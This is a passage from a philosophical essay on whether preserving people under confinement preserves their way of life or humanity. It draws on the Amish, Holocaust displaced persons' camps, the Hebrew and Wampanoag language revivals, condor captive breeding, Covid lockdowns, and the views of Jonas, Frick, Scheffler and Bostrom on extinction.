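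The Old Order Amish in the United States are a harder case than the monks because they bring up children in seclusion. They limit their use of modern technology and usually end school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school at that point, despite a state law that required schooling until sixteen. An objective list that put the threshold for education at sixteen would count these children as deprived, although many grow up to have close families, skilled work and neighbours who need them.

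A second proposal leaves the decision to the group's own informed choice. This respects the monks, and to some extent the Amish, who baptise people only when they are old enough to decide. Most young Amish do join the church, after a few years in which many see something of the outside world. But a young woman who refuses may have to leave with eight years of schooling and few friends elsewhere. The proposal also doesn't settle what she was owed at ten. Allowing the group to choose can mean allowing parents or elders to choose for everyone. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part in *Yoder*, said the court should have asked the children, since one might want to be a pianist or an astronaut.

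Sometimes informed choice is impossible. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean drive off visitors with arrows, and India forbids anyone to approach. They cannot know much about what they are refusing, and the contact needed to tell them might kill them, because they probably have little immunity to common diseases. When a British officer took six islanders away in 1880, the two adults soon fell ill and died. The islanders lack medicine, which would count against their lives on an objective list of goods, but trying to supply it could be fatal. Their refusal of contact for more than a century is the best available evidence of their choice, and outsiders have good reason to respect it.

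A mixture seems better than either proposal alone. It would guarantee a short list of things that people need in order to choose how to live, such as safety from violence, enough education to understand other ways of life, and a realistic way to leave. Beyond that, people could decide for themselves how much company, technology or public life they wanted. The Carthusians would meet this standard, and so would the Amish if their schooling and the help available to people who leave were good enough. People could investigate that without deciding whether farming with horses is a good life. For the Sentinelese, outsiders would have to accept that teaching them about other ways of life is too dangerous.

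Even a short list is not neutral, because it gives individual choice an importance that some communities deny. People would also still argue about thresholds under the mixture, as Wisconsin and the Amish did about two years of school. But it does not require anyone to rank cultures or decide whose life is worth living, and it gives a clear answer about the facility, because the residents had no say in its rules, the staff may punish them for teaching their own children, and nobody can leave. If ten thousand volunteers lived under the same rules and could go home whenever they liked, an outsider might still think them unwise but would have to object on different grounds.

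## Can survivors rebuild what was lost?

A government could defend the facility by pointing out that only living people have a chance of recovering a way of life. If the doors open, the baker can go back to her oven and the grandmother can sing her forbidden song aloud. This reply fits the conditional reading.

### The restoration sum

The reply can be written as a sum. Let *B* be the value of the restricted lives that people lead in the meantime, *p* the chance that they or their descendants will restore what they lost, and *R* the value of what they would then have:

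value of preserving people now = *B* + *p* × *R*

If nobody survives, the value is zero. Suppose that restoration would add a value *R* of 100 and has a probability *p* of 0.2. If the restricted lives have no value, as the strong reading claims, then *B* is 0 and the total is 20. If those lives are worse than nothing, with a *B* of −10, the total is still 10. With that *B*, survival is better than nobody surviving only if the probability of restoration is above 10%.

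Someone who accepts the strong reading can therefore still have a reason to keep people alive. If the restricted lives are good on the whole, the possibility of restoration isn't needed to justify preserving them.

A long wait makes restoration harder to justify if the restricted lives are bad. If each generation's confinement is worth −10, three generations bring *B* to −30, and the chance of restoration must then be greater than 30%.

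| Chance of restoration | *B* = 0 | *B* = −10 | *B* = −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 20 |

Waiting also tends to lower *p*, because the people who remember the old life die. People other than the survivors could sometimes restore it too. A scholar might learn the language of a people who have died out from an archive, so *p* should strictly be the amount by which survival raises the chance of restoration.

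### Living for someone else's future

The sum leaves out who receives each value. If the doors open after sixty years, most of the people who spent their adult lives inside will be dead, and their grandchildren will enjoy *R*. The American philosopher John Rawls criticised utilitarians for this kind of reasoning, which treats one person's loss and another's gain as if both belonged to a single life. Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means leads to a similar complaint, because on the government's defence the residents are kept alive for the sake of later generations.

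Part of the answer lies in the word "merely". Many parents accept hard lives so that their children can have better ones, and a resident who willingly keeps a language alive for her grandchildren has made their future one of her own purposes. But the government would have to ask her. It also could not stop feeding anyone on the grounds that the total was negative, since it would still owe them the respect that Raz and Velleman describe.

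The objection is harder to answer when it concerns births. If officials encouraged the residents to have children so that someone would still be there when the doors opened, they would be creating restricted lives for the sake of a good those children might never see. Nobody can ask the children beforehand. A woman in the same place who has a baby because she wants to love and raise one is not using the child in this way.

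### The displaced persons' camps

Jewish survivors of the Holocaust began rebuilding while they were still in displaced persons camps. More than 250,000 Jews lived in camps and towns in Germany, Austria and Italy between 1945 and 1952, most of them waiting to emigrate, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Displaced Persons*.

At first, conditions were close to those in the facility. In the summer of 1945, President Truman's envoy Earl Harrison found many survivors living under guard behind barbed wire, with no work and no social or cultural activities, according to Kurt Grossmann's summary in *The Jewish DP Problem* (1951). Some still had only their striped concentration camp clothes to wear.

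The birth rate in the displaced persons camps soon became famous. Yad Vashem's *The Return to Life in the Displaced Persons Camps, 1945-1956* reports that the camps had hardly any children under five in the first months after the war. According to the Jewish Women's Archive's *She'erit ha-Peletah*, the number of Jewish children under five in the American zone of Germany rose from 120 in January 1946 to 4,430 that September. It gives a birth rate of 50.2 per thousand people for 1947, when the rate in the United States was about 27.

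Both figures need some care. Families arriving from the east brought some of the small children with them. The historian Atina Grossmann attributes the figure of 50.2 to "some observers" in *Displaced Persons im besetzten Deutschland*. The camps also had an unusual mix of ages. Kurt Grossmann cites a 1948 survey in which 62.7% of the Jewish population was between 18 and 45, and almost nobody was over 70. Such a group will have many births even if its families are of ordinary size. But the boom was real, since about a third of the 37,527 Jewish women of childbearing age in the American zone were pregnant or had a new baby in 1947.

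A high birth rate by itself shows only that a group is surviving biologically. The schools and newspapers are better evidence that survivors were rebuilding what they had lost. Residents set up schools in every camp, and the American zone alone eventually had more than 800 teachers. The Jewish Virtual Library's *World War II* puts the number of pupils at about 12,000 at one point. By 1948, another 8,412 people in that zone were learning trades such as dressmaking at sixty vocational schools.

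The Jewish Virtual Library counts some 70 newspapers, while the museum counts more than 170 publications. *Like mushrooms after the rain*, The Forward's review of Ella Florsheim's history of Yiddish culture in the camps, gives about 450, but that total includes brochures, textbooks, religious books and fiction. One editor found some bent Hebrew type in a half-ruined printing house in Frankfurt, and Jewish typesetters repaired it. Some young readers preferred Yiddish in Latin letters because, after a few years without schooling during the war, they had lost touch with the Hebrew alphabet in which it is normally written.

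The residents had resources that the facility's rules would deny them. Most were adults who remembered Jewish life before the war. Trained teachers were scarce because the Nazis had deliberately killed Jewish intellectuals, but three women from a network of religious girls' schools in Poland had survived together and re-established it in Germany. Other teachers came from abroad. In June 1947, the authorities agreed to admit 90 teachers from Palestine, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *90 Teachers from Palestine Going to Dp Camps to Instruct 20,000 Children* (1947). The residents also largely governed themselves, with elected committees, their own police and, for a time, their own courts.

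By late summer 1946, most Jewish displaced persons were people who had survived the war in the Soviet Union, where they had faced hunger and forced labour but not the death camps. They were more likely than other survivors to arrive with relatives, and some had worked as teachers or nurses in the Soviet Union. The displaced persons camps are therefore weaker evidence than they seem of what people can rebuild after losing everything.

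The residents did not think newspapers and schools made up for being unable to leave. In the summer of 1947, British forces sent more than 4,000 passengers of the *Exodus* back to Germany after the ship had reached the coast of Palestine. Abraham Hyman, an American army officer who advised on Jewish affairs, wrote in his introduction to Kurt Grossmann's book that the displaced persons then felt trapped and began to suspect that their rescue was part of a plan "to prolong their agony". His account suggests that some survivors judged their own survival much as the conditional reading would imply, and valued it less when leaving seemed impossible.

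Most of them did leave the camps. According to the museum, about 136,000 went to Israel and more than 80,000 to the United States. They did not restore the Jewish towns of Poland and Lithuania, and few tried to. Atina Grossmann describes life in the camps as partly a "final efflorescence" of a culture the Nazis had destroyed. The camps' Yiddish newspapers and theatres closed when the residents left. For most people, *R* turned out to be a good life somewhere else, in which they kept some of the old customs.

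### Reviving Hebrew and Wampanoag

"Speak Yiddish but learn Hebrew" was a common slogan in the camps, and the children learned Hebrew so eagerly that the Yiddish poet Jacob Pat complained in 1947 that people were driving his language out. Seventy years earlier, Hebrew had been nobody's mother tongue. Jews had stopped speaking it day to day by about the third century, but they went on praying, studying and writing letters in it.

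Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a journalist, moved to Jerusalem in 1881 and with his wife Devora raised their son to speak only Hebrew. He invented words for things that don't appear in the old texts, such as ice cream. Schools in the new Jewish farming villages did more to spread the language than any one family, because children taught in Hebrew later spoke it at home with their own children. In a count during the First World War, about 40% of the Jews in Palestine gave Hebrew as their main language. About nine million people speak it today.

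The Wampanoag of southeastern Massachusetts had less to work with. Nobody had spoken their language fluently for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe, began trying to revive it in 1993. She studied linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where she worked with Kenneth Hale. Their sources were deeds, wills and letters that Wampanoag people had written for themselves, and a Bible published in 1663 by John Eliot, a missionary who wanted the Wampanoag to give up their religion, and his Native translators. They used related languages to fill in missing words and sounds. Baird's daughter, born in 2004, grew up as the first native speaker in generations, and the tribe now has teachers and a school for young children.

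| | Living memory | Texts | Teachers | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced persons' camps | Adults raised in the culture | Few at first, so residents printed their own | Survivors and volunteers from abroad | Self-government, but little chance to emigrate before 1948 |
| Hebrew | Many readers, no native speakers | Nearly three thousand years of writing | Religious scholars and village schoolteachers | Jewish settlements ran their own schools |
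| Wampanoag | No fluent speakers | A Bible, deeds, wills and letters | Baird, her colleagues and later their students | No ban on teaching the language |

The Wampanoag used texts and training to make up for the lack of living memory. Nothing similar can make up for a lack of freedom, because a community that is forbidden to teach its children can use its books and teachers only in secret.

Neither revival restored its language exactly. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that Israelis speak a hybrid of Hebrew and the languages of the people who revived it, especially Yiddish. This seems a weak reason to call the Hebrew revival a failure, since every living language changes, but it raises a question about what *R* measures. A Wampanoag child who can talk with her mother in the language has gained something valuable, even if a speaker from 1663 would find the child's accent strange.

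### Condors without their place

Keepers can sustain a captive animal population for generations without preserving its way of life. The best-known dispute over whether to do this concerned the California condor, a species of vulture. After six birds disappeared in the winter of 1984–85, only nine remained in the wild. The US Fish and Wildlife Service decided to capture them all and breed them in zoos.

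David Brower, the founder of Friends of the Earth, had opposed capture since the start of the decade. He claimed that flesh, blood, bone and feathers make up only about five per cent of a condor and that the rest is place. On this view, a caged condor is hardly a condor, much as Aristotle thought that a dead hand was a hand only in name. Some opponents said that if the species could not live free, people should let it die with dignity. The National Audubon Society, which accepted some captive breeding, sued to keep the last birds wild. One of its worries was that the government would lose interest in protecting land with no condors on it. Capturing the birds to keep them alive could therefore have lowered the chance of restoring their way of life.

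Audubon lost its case. In April 1987 biologists trapped the last wild condor, a male called AC-9, which brought the number in captivity to 27. Releases began in 1992, and by the end of 2023 there were about 560 condors, more than 340 of them in the wild. AC-9 returned to the wild in 2002. If Brower's side had won, the species would probably have died out.

The releases also showed that he had been partly right. Keepers had raised many of the first chicks with hand puppets that looked like adult condors, to keep them from getting used to people. Without real adults to learn from, some young condors perched on power poles and landed near houses. Keepers later put young birds with older ones before release, and their behaviour improved. The condors' surroundings are also still unsafe, because they eat carcasses that contain fragments of lead bullets. Biologists regularly trap wild birds to test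 their blood and treat the ones that are poisoned.

### How long sheep take to learn a migration

Bighorn sheep and moose in the western United States follow the new spring plants up the mountains as they appear. Hunting and disease wiped out many sheep herds, and wildlife managers later replaced them with animals from elsewhere. Jesmer and colleagues (2018), in *Is ungulate migration culturally transmitted?*, used tracking collars to find out whether the newcomers migrated too.

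In herds that had lived in one place for centuries, most of the sheep migrated. Jesmer and colleagues also followed 80 sheep that managers had moved within the previous decade, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Bighorn Sheep and Moose Learn Migration Then Pass Knowledge on to Next Generation*. Only seven of these migrated, and all seven had joined herds that managers had re-established three decades earlier. The others stayed and ate the plants around them. Since animals from migratory herds stopped migrating after being moved somewhere unfamiliar, the researchers concluded that genes were unlikely to be the main cause of migration. The seven had probably learned from sheep that already knew the route.

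The researchers estimated that a relocated population needs about forty years before most of its sheep migrate, and about ninety years for moose. They compared herds of different ages instead of following one herd for that long, so the estimate assumes that the older herds began much as the new ones have. Moose may be slower because they are more solitary and so have fewer chances to learn from each other, according to National Geographic. In a radio report republished by WSKG (2018), Jesmer described how each generation learns something about the land and passes it on to its young, who add to it. The sheep had no texts or recordings, so a herd without teachers had to work out its route from scratch.

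Matthew Kauffman, who also worked on the study, says in Pitchstone Waters' *Learning to Migrate* that the best way to preserve migrations is to protect the land the animals cross, which also preserves their knowledge of it.

### A bird that forgot its song

The regent honeyeater, an Australian bird, has lost much of its song even in the wild. Only about 300 are left, spread over a huge area, so a young male may grow up without hearing an older one sing. Ross Crates and colleagues (2021) studied recordings of wild males and found that about 12% had copied other species, such as friarbirds and currawongs, and did not sing their own species' song at all. Males with unusual songs were less likely to find a mate.

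The honeyeater's survival is harder to separate from its way of life than the sheep's was. The birds lost their song because so few survived, and losing it may now reduce their numbers further. Zookeepers have played recordings to young captive males and housed them with wild-born singers, and some have learned the old song. The recordings served part of the purpose that Eliot's Bible did when the Wampanoag revived their language.

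### Where the comparison with people fails

Animals show how knowledge disappears and how long it takes to return, but they are a poor guide to what anyone owes people. Unlike a condor, the baker can agree to captivity or refuse it, and can want future generations to live in the same place. Biologists could reasonably decide for the condor AC-9, but a government that captured the last speakers of a language and arranged their marriages would be committing a serious crime, even if the language recovered.

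Biologists can also judge fairly well whether they have restored a condor population, because they can compare it with how condors used to live. People can live well without returning to an earlier way of life. Condors living in the middle of Chicago would count as a failed restoration, but the displaced persons who went there and opened shops do not.

People can also lose more than animals do, because they know what has happened to them. A relocated sheep probably does not grieve for a valley it cannot remember. But people can write down what they know for future readers, which gives them a way to recover that sheep don't have.

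### Agamben and the 2020 lockdowns

In the spring of 2020, governments suspended much of ordinary life for billions of people to keep them alive. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben became the most prominent critic who saw this as survival at the expense of everything else. In *Homo Sacer* (1995), he had contrasted a particular way of living with "bare life", the life of someone whom those in power have stripped of legal and political standing.

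In his first article on the subject, published in late February when Italy had closed off only a few towns, Agamben dismissed the measures as a response to an invented epidemic no worse than flu. He was badly wrong, since more than 70,000 Italians had died of Covid-19 by the end of the year. In March he made an argument that did not depend on this mistake. He wrote that Italians had given up work, friendships and even funerals to avoid falling ill, so they evidently no longer believed in anything except bare life. He asked what kind of society values nothing but survival.

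The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, an old friend of Agamben's, responded to his first article by recalling that some thirty years earlier, when doctors said Nancy needed a heart transplant, Agamben had advised him against it. Nancy thought he would soon have died if he had listened. After the transplant he lived until 2021 and wrote many books, using those years for the things Agamben cared about. In reply to Agamben's later argument, the philosopher Anastasia Berg said that people were staying at home to protect parents and friends whose company was part of the normal life they wanted back, not for the sake of mere survival.

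Berg's answer seems right about many people's motives. The restoration sum also supports lockdowns more strongly than the facility, because Italy's first national lockdown lasted about two months and cafés, weddings and football were very likely to return. With *p* close to 1, people can reasonably accept a bad *B*. But the sum does not fit lockdowns exactly, since most people who stayed at home would have survived anyway. Healthy young people gave up part of their lives largely to keep older and sicker people alive, and they could object that the government was using them as means.

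In *Lockdowns and Life-Value*, Noonan (2021) takes this objection seriously, imagining someone who wants as much experience as possible from her only life and would rather risk infection than stay at home. He agrees that the harm of even a temporary lockdown is "real and permanent". A person with a limited number of years cannot make up for a missed good by having a different one later, and she may feel its loss even if she gets two of the same kind. *B* therefore stays in the sum after restoration succeeds.

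Noonan nevertheless concludes that lockdowns can be legitimate. He argues that people should want the most life for everyone because they depend on others for food, language and friendship, and that someone who dies loses all of her future. His example is Dr Rieux in Albert Camus's novel *The Plague*, who stays to fight an epidemic because he cannot separate his own good from that of the town. But Rieux chose to stay, and a lockdown also binds people who would have chosen differently. Noonan gives them a reason to accept some sacrifice. Whether a particular lockdown required too much depends on how many lives it saved and how long it lasted.

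Agamben's complaint is most convincing where the suspension caused someone a permanent loss. Many care homes kept visitors out for months, and a ninety-year-old woman with less than a year to live might have spent most of it without seeing her children. Italy banned funeral ceremonies from March until early May. Families could hold a memorial later, but they could not go back and sit with a dying father.

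### What makes a loss permanent

The ninety-year-old's loss was permanent because her time ran out, even though visits later resumed. A people's loss can become permanent when the last person with a skill dies without teaching it or leaving a record others could learn from. British colonists and the diseases they brought killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians in the nineteenth century. People of Tasmanian Aboriginal descent have since found that too little survives of any one of the island's languages to revive it, so they have built a new language, palawa kani, from the remains of several. This is a real achievement, but it does not bring back the separate languages.

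Records cannot bring back a practice that depends on something outside the community, as Crow practices depended on enemies and buffalo. They also cannot replace a particular place that a mine or reservoir has destroyed. Survivors can often get teachers and books from outsiders, as the displaced persons did, unless all of humanity has suffered the same loss.

A way of life can also end because the descendants do not want it. If the doors opened after sixty years, the baker's great-grandchildren might prefer the language of the town outside. Whether that would be another loss caused by the facility depends partly on whether they ever had a chance to learn the old language and decide for themselves.

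People can declare a loss permanent too early. In 1900 a sensible observer would have called the Wampanoag language dead, and in 1880 few people expected children to grow up speaking Hebrew, yet both languages have been revived. For people in the facility, the chance of rebuilding depends heavily on how long they wait. Someone who was thirty when the government moved her can still teach the songs twenty years later, at fifty. After sixty years she is ninety or dead, and restoration depends mainly on what she was able to write down.

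## Does keeping the species alive preserve humanity?

Suppose a plague kills everyone except the facility's residents and staff, and the staff carry on with the meals, the medical care and the rules. A biologist would say that the species had survived, in far greater numbers than the California condor, but whether humanity has survived depends on what "humanity" means.

### The species and what people value in it

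In the dictionary sense, humanity is all living human beings, so it ends when the last one dies. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that people who worry about extinction usually mean more than this. She describes three cases in which the species survives but these people would hardly be relieved. In the first, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, so nobody can make music or discoveries or use complex language. In the third, everyone alive is wretched, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny.

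These cases suggest that people want to preserve human abilities, achievements and flourishing. But if humanity consists only of those, it could outlast human beings. Finneron-Burns imagines people copying their minds into machines, which go on doing science, enjoying art and caring for each other after the last human body has died. Nick Bostrom would count this as humanity's survival, because he defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Toby Ord would also include any new kinds of moral agent that people bring about. Derek Shiller has argued that if artificial beings would live much better lives than ours, we should arrange our own extinction to make room for them.

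Finneron-Burns rejects this. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and she requires both parts. To explain why the bodies matter, she uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. From the point of view of the universe, it may not matter who writes the symphonies, but it matters to people because they feel a kinship with other humans.

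Her definition oddly implies that if a tyrant made everyone wretched for thirty years and then died, humanity would have gone extinct and come back. She also considers the view that flourishing gives humanity its value without being part of what humanity is. That view seems better because it implies that humanity survived the tyrant, though in a terrible state, and that people who are already suffering still belong to humanity.

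The better view is that humanity has survived in the last settlement, because the people there still reason, tell stories and bring up children, but this doesn't settle how much of what is valuable in human life has survived.

### Jonas on the duty that there be people

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) argued that modern technology had made the living responsible for the existence of future people. Until the twentieth century nobody could end the human race, so moral rules took its existence for granted and dealt with how to treat people alive at the same time.

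He did not think existing moral theories could account for this. Under Kant's test, a person may act on a principle only if she could will everyone to act on it without contradicting herself. But there is no contradiction in the idea that the human race will end, or that people now alive will secure their happiness in a way that prevents later generations from existing. Appealing to rights does not help either, because people who may never exist have no right to come into existence.

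Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Of his three other wordings, one forbids destroying the future possibility of such life, another forbids compromising the conditions for humanity's indefinite continuation, and the third requires us to include "the future wholeness of Man" among the objects of our will. He presents them all as versions of one principle, but they require different things. The last settlement might satisfy the wording about continuation, since its people could survive indefinitely, and still fail the one about wholeness.

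The word "genuine" matters because, as Theis (2019) explains in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, Jonas thought ethics has to consider the integrity of human nature as well as physical survival. Among the threats to that integrity, he listed drugging schoolchildren so that they want to learn, calming aggressive people by electrically stimulating their brains, and producing happiness by stimulation, without anything to be happy about. He thought each of these brings responsible people a little closer to being "programmed behavior systems". By that standard, the residents of the facility still live genuine human lives, because they make promises, look after their children and decide whether to break a rule. Huxley's lift operator does hardly any of this, although he may be happier.

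In his later book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas ranked the duty to ensure that there are people in the future above the duty to ensure that they live well. Their existence comes first because only people can take responsibility for anything. According to a passage quoted by Philosophy World Democracy, bearing responsibility obliges people to make it possible for others to bear it in the future.

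Jonas applied this order very strictly. In the 1972 talk he said the human series ought to go on even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness, and even if immorality outweighed morality. This is as far from the strong reading as anyone has gone. On this view, people living under a permanent tyranny would have to keep having children so that the world still contained someone capable of responsibility, whether or not the children would have good lives. The complaint about officials who encourage births for the sake of a later restoration applies more strongly to Jonas, since he does not require any prospect of restoration.

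Jonas also needs more support for this order than the fact that people must exist before they can live well. A school must have pupils before it can teach them well, but it does not follow that filling the classrooms matters more than the teaching. Jonas has to add that the existence of responsible beings is good in itself. He argued for this through metaphysics, claiming that living nature contains purposes and therefore values. Theis regards this foundation as both the most distinctive and the most problematic part of Jonas's ethics.

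A 2013 thesis, *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, tries to defend Jonas's imperative against objections. It argues that if ethical conduct has objective value, we must not destroy the conditions that make it possible, including the existence of human beings. But this makes the species important only because its members can act ethically. If other beings could do so too, the same reasoning would protect them, and the human species would have no special claim to protection.

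Jonas also held that no improvement in people's lives is worth even a slight chance of ending humanity. The thesis points out that caution has risks too, because a society that gave up modern technology might be unable to deflect an asteroid. If every course of action carries some chance of extinction, a rule against taking any such chance forbids all of them. The thesis instead advises studying the possible effects of technology as well as we can and giving more weight to the bad ones.

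### Frick on the value of humanity

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that the main difference seems to be whether others survive them, and asks why this is so important. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares the answer that we should maximise the number of happy lives with the one he defends, that humanity itself has final value.

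The first answer makes the length of humanity's existence irrelevant. A trillion happy people living all at once, followed by extinction, would be as good as the same number living a few billion at a time over many thousands of years. The answer also implies that couples have a reason to have more happy children simply to add to the total. Many people think, as the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. If they are right, it is not obvious why anyone should mind if humanity peacefully stopped having children.

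Frick's argument explains why people might mind without requiring them to want a larger population:

1. Humanity has final value because of what human beings can do.
2. The right response to something with final value is to cherish and protect it, which does not commit us to making more of it.
3. Human beings die, so humanity can last only if new people replace them.
4. Therefore we have a reason to make sure that there are future people, even if we have no reason to make the population larger.

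In a passage quoted by Finneron-Burns, Frick lists what is special about humanity: complex language and rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the ability to produce and appreciate art, music and science, and a sense of history. He ends the list with "and so on", without giving a full definition. He says that if each generation began from nothing, without knowing that any earlier one had existed, the species would survive, "but a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

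This is close to the moderate reading, applied to the species. It also explains what is wrong with the rules in the last settlement. The people there are born with every ability on Frick's list, but the staff forbid them to teach their old language and customs, so after two or three generations the children will know little of what anyone did before the plague. They would still be better off than Frick's isolated generations, because their parents and grandparents could tell them something about the past.

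Finneron-Burns objects that step 2 confuses humans with humanity. We can want the Great Sphinx of Giza to last without wanting a second one, because the first does not need replacing. Human beings do, so if valuing them did not commit us to creating more, we could value them and still let the species die out. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones.

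The forest analogy seems to support Frick's argument more than it weakens it. A forester who loves an old wood plants saplings for the sake of the wood, and need not think that the world would be better with as many trees as possible. Frick's argument requires only that people have the same attitude to humanity. It doesn't settle how large the population has to be. Ten thousand people might be enough to keep humanity going, and none of the four steps implies that eight billion would be better.

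Frick also disagrees with Jonas about the importance of how people live. In another passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he says that we have reason to want a flourishing humanity, not one that "grimly soldiers on". His argument would therefore give little or no reason to keep having children if everyone were going to be permanently wretched. It would still not justify killing anyone, for the reasons Raz gives about respecting people.

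### Scheffler's world without children

While Frick starts from the value of humanity, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what people now alive would lose if they knew that nobody would come after them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which women have stopped conceiving and nobody has been born for twenty-five years. Everyone alive will live a normal lifespan, but the human race will then end.

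Scheffler predicts that many people would become apathetic or despairing. Some projects, such as medical research that takes fifty years to produce a treatment, would clearly lose their point. He thinks other activities would also suffer, including art, scholarship, political reform and perhaps even enjoying a good meal. Because the infertility shortens nobody's life, the despair could not come from people's fear for themselves or their friends. In the Boston Review extract *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that, in a specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than the human race's. We can treat things as mattering while knowing that we will die, but he thinks this would be much harder if we knew that humanity was about to end.

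Scheffler offers no survey to support this conjecture about how people would react, but it is plausible for at least some activities. In the scenario, however, people lose both the descendants they might have had and everyone who might have carried on what they value. To find out which loss matters, we need cases in which only one of them occurs.

The Shakers are close to an example of people losing only their descendants. Members of this Christian sect are celibate, and it has lasted in the United States since 1774 by taking in converts and, for a long time, orphans. The several thousand Shakers of the mid-nineteenth century did not expect to have children in the community, yet they built villages, wrote hymns and made furniture that people still copy. They could do this with confidence partly because outsiders kept having children, some of whom might join. The Shakers therefore depended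 on there being future people, who did not have to be their own descendants.

Jonas mentions another way for the species to survive without new generations. If people abolished death, he wrote, they would have to abolish birth too, leaving a world of old age without youth. In such a world the medical researcher could finish her fifty-year project herself, scholars would keep their readers, and reformers could see their reforms through. Much of what Scheffler thinks infertility would ruin might therefore survive it. But no one would see the world for the first time. Jonas considered this a great loss, and so would anyone who had wanted to bring up a child.

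The residents of the facility are almost the reverse of the Shakers. They have many descendants, but the rules prevent those descendants from carrying on their festivals, crafts and language. A songwriter there is in some ways as badly off as one in Scheffler's world, since nobody will be allowed to learn her songs after she dies. But she could still enjoy her grandchildren and hope that they will be happy.

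For most projects, then, it seems to matter more that someone carries on what we value than that our own descendants exist. Family life is an exception, since many parents want grandchildren whatever the grandchildren believe. Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the species will come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks there may also be impartial reasons to prolong it, but that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it. On his view, our distant descendants could face a painful conflict between what they owe to the people and projects they love and what would be best overall.

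### Trisel's reply

Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, had already denied that life would be pointless without future generations. He was answering the philosopher Ernest Partridge, who held that people have a basic need to care about things that will outlast them, and that without posterity their lives would be "confined, empty, bleak, pointless, and morally impoverished". Trisel thought this claim "greatly exaggerated". He considered a case much like Scheffler's, in which people stop having children and the species dies out over 110 to 120 years.

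Trisel observes that "pointless" can mean either that a person has no goals or that she can no longer achieve the goals she has. People without descendants can still have plenty of goals, and only some of those goals become impossible to achieve. Someone who wants readers in a thousand years will fail if nobody is alive then, but people graduate, marry, travel and finish books within their own lifetimes. A nurse or a postman may never have hoped to leave a lasting trace. Other people want wild animals to flourish, which might be more likely if humanity were gone.

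He has less sympathy for people who want to be remembered for ever. He compares trying to leave an everlasting trace to trying to jump to the moon, which nobody is distressed at being unable to do. He also points out that achieving goals is not all that makes life worth living. People enjoy beautiful things and the company of their families and friends, whether or not anyone will exist in the next century.

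Trisel's reply works well against Partridge's sweeping claim and against the strong reading, since a woman in a childless world who plays cards with her sister has something good in her life. The reply is less complete as an answer to Scheffler, who predicts that people would lose interest even in things they could still enjoy, not just in goals aimed at the distant future. The villagers of Marienthal similarly stopped borrowing library books, though they had more time than ever to read. Trisel could answer that people who lost interest in this way would be making a mistake. Scheffler's scenario is better suited to asking whether people would despair than whether they would have good reason to.

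There is also a middle position. People can realistically want a few younger people to sing their songs, even if it is unrealistic to want the songs to last for ever. Similarly, a teacher may want to have pupils even if she expects them to forget her. Trisel's comparison with jumping to the moon therefore does not apply to most of what people hope to pass on.

### Catastrophes that leave people alive

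Researchers who study threats to humanity have included something like the objection in their definitions. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He divided these risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". In a bang, everyone dies suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but civilisation never recovers or advances. In a shriek, an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow part of what would be desirable, perhaps because a repressive world government controls it. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises but gradually loses what people now value.

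Bostrom later replaced these names with plainer ones. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and sorted such catastrophes into categories that roughly match Bostrom's.

| What happens | Bostrom (2013) | Ord (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Human extinction | Extinction |
| People live on, but civilisation never recovers or advances | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
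| Civilisation lasts in a terrible form | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Civilisation reaches a high level and then loses it for good | Subsequent ruination | No separate category |

Ord divides dystopias into three kinds by who wants them. In the first, nobody does, but people are caught in a system that none of them can change. In the second, a few people force it on everyone else. In the third, most people want it because they have failed to see what is wrong with it. The last settlement is a dystopia of the second kind if the staff can keep the rules in force for ever. *Brave New World* is mostly of the third kind, though a few people arranged for everyone else to want it.

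Like the conditional reading, these definitions count a disaster only if it is permanent. If the staff die out after sixty years and the residents' grandchildren rebuild the world, humanity has kept its potential and no existential catastrophe has occurred, even though two generations may have lived and died without a vote, a festival or a useful job. The definitions are meant for comparing threats to humanity's whole future, and they are little help in judging how bad those sixty years were for the people inside.

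In another respect, the definitions count far more outcomes as catastrophes than the objection does. If everyone on Earth adopted a life like that of the Old Order Amish and kept to it for a million years, people would have families, neighbours, worship and needed work, so step 1 of the objection gives no reason to object. Yet Bostrom would classify this as permanent stagnation, because humanity would never reach the technological level he thinks would allow a far better future. Someone can accept the whole "form without substance" objection and still not consider this outcome a catastrophe.

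The term "normative extinction", from Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, fits the objection better. It means that the species survives without something essential. The term doesn't depend on any view about what humanity might one day achieve. A world in which nobody could reason would qualify, however advanced its machines were. But the term is unclear if "essential" is left undefined. A believer might say that a world without religion had undergone normative extinction, and an atheist living happily in it would disagree. So the problem of who decides what people need also applies to the species.

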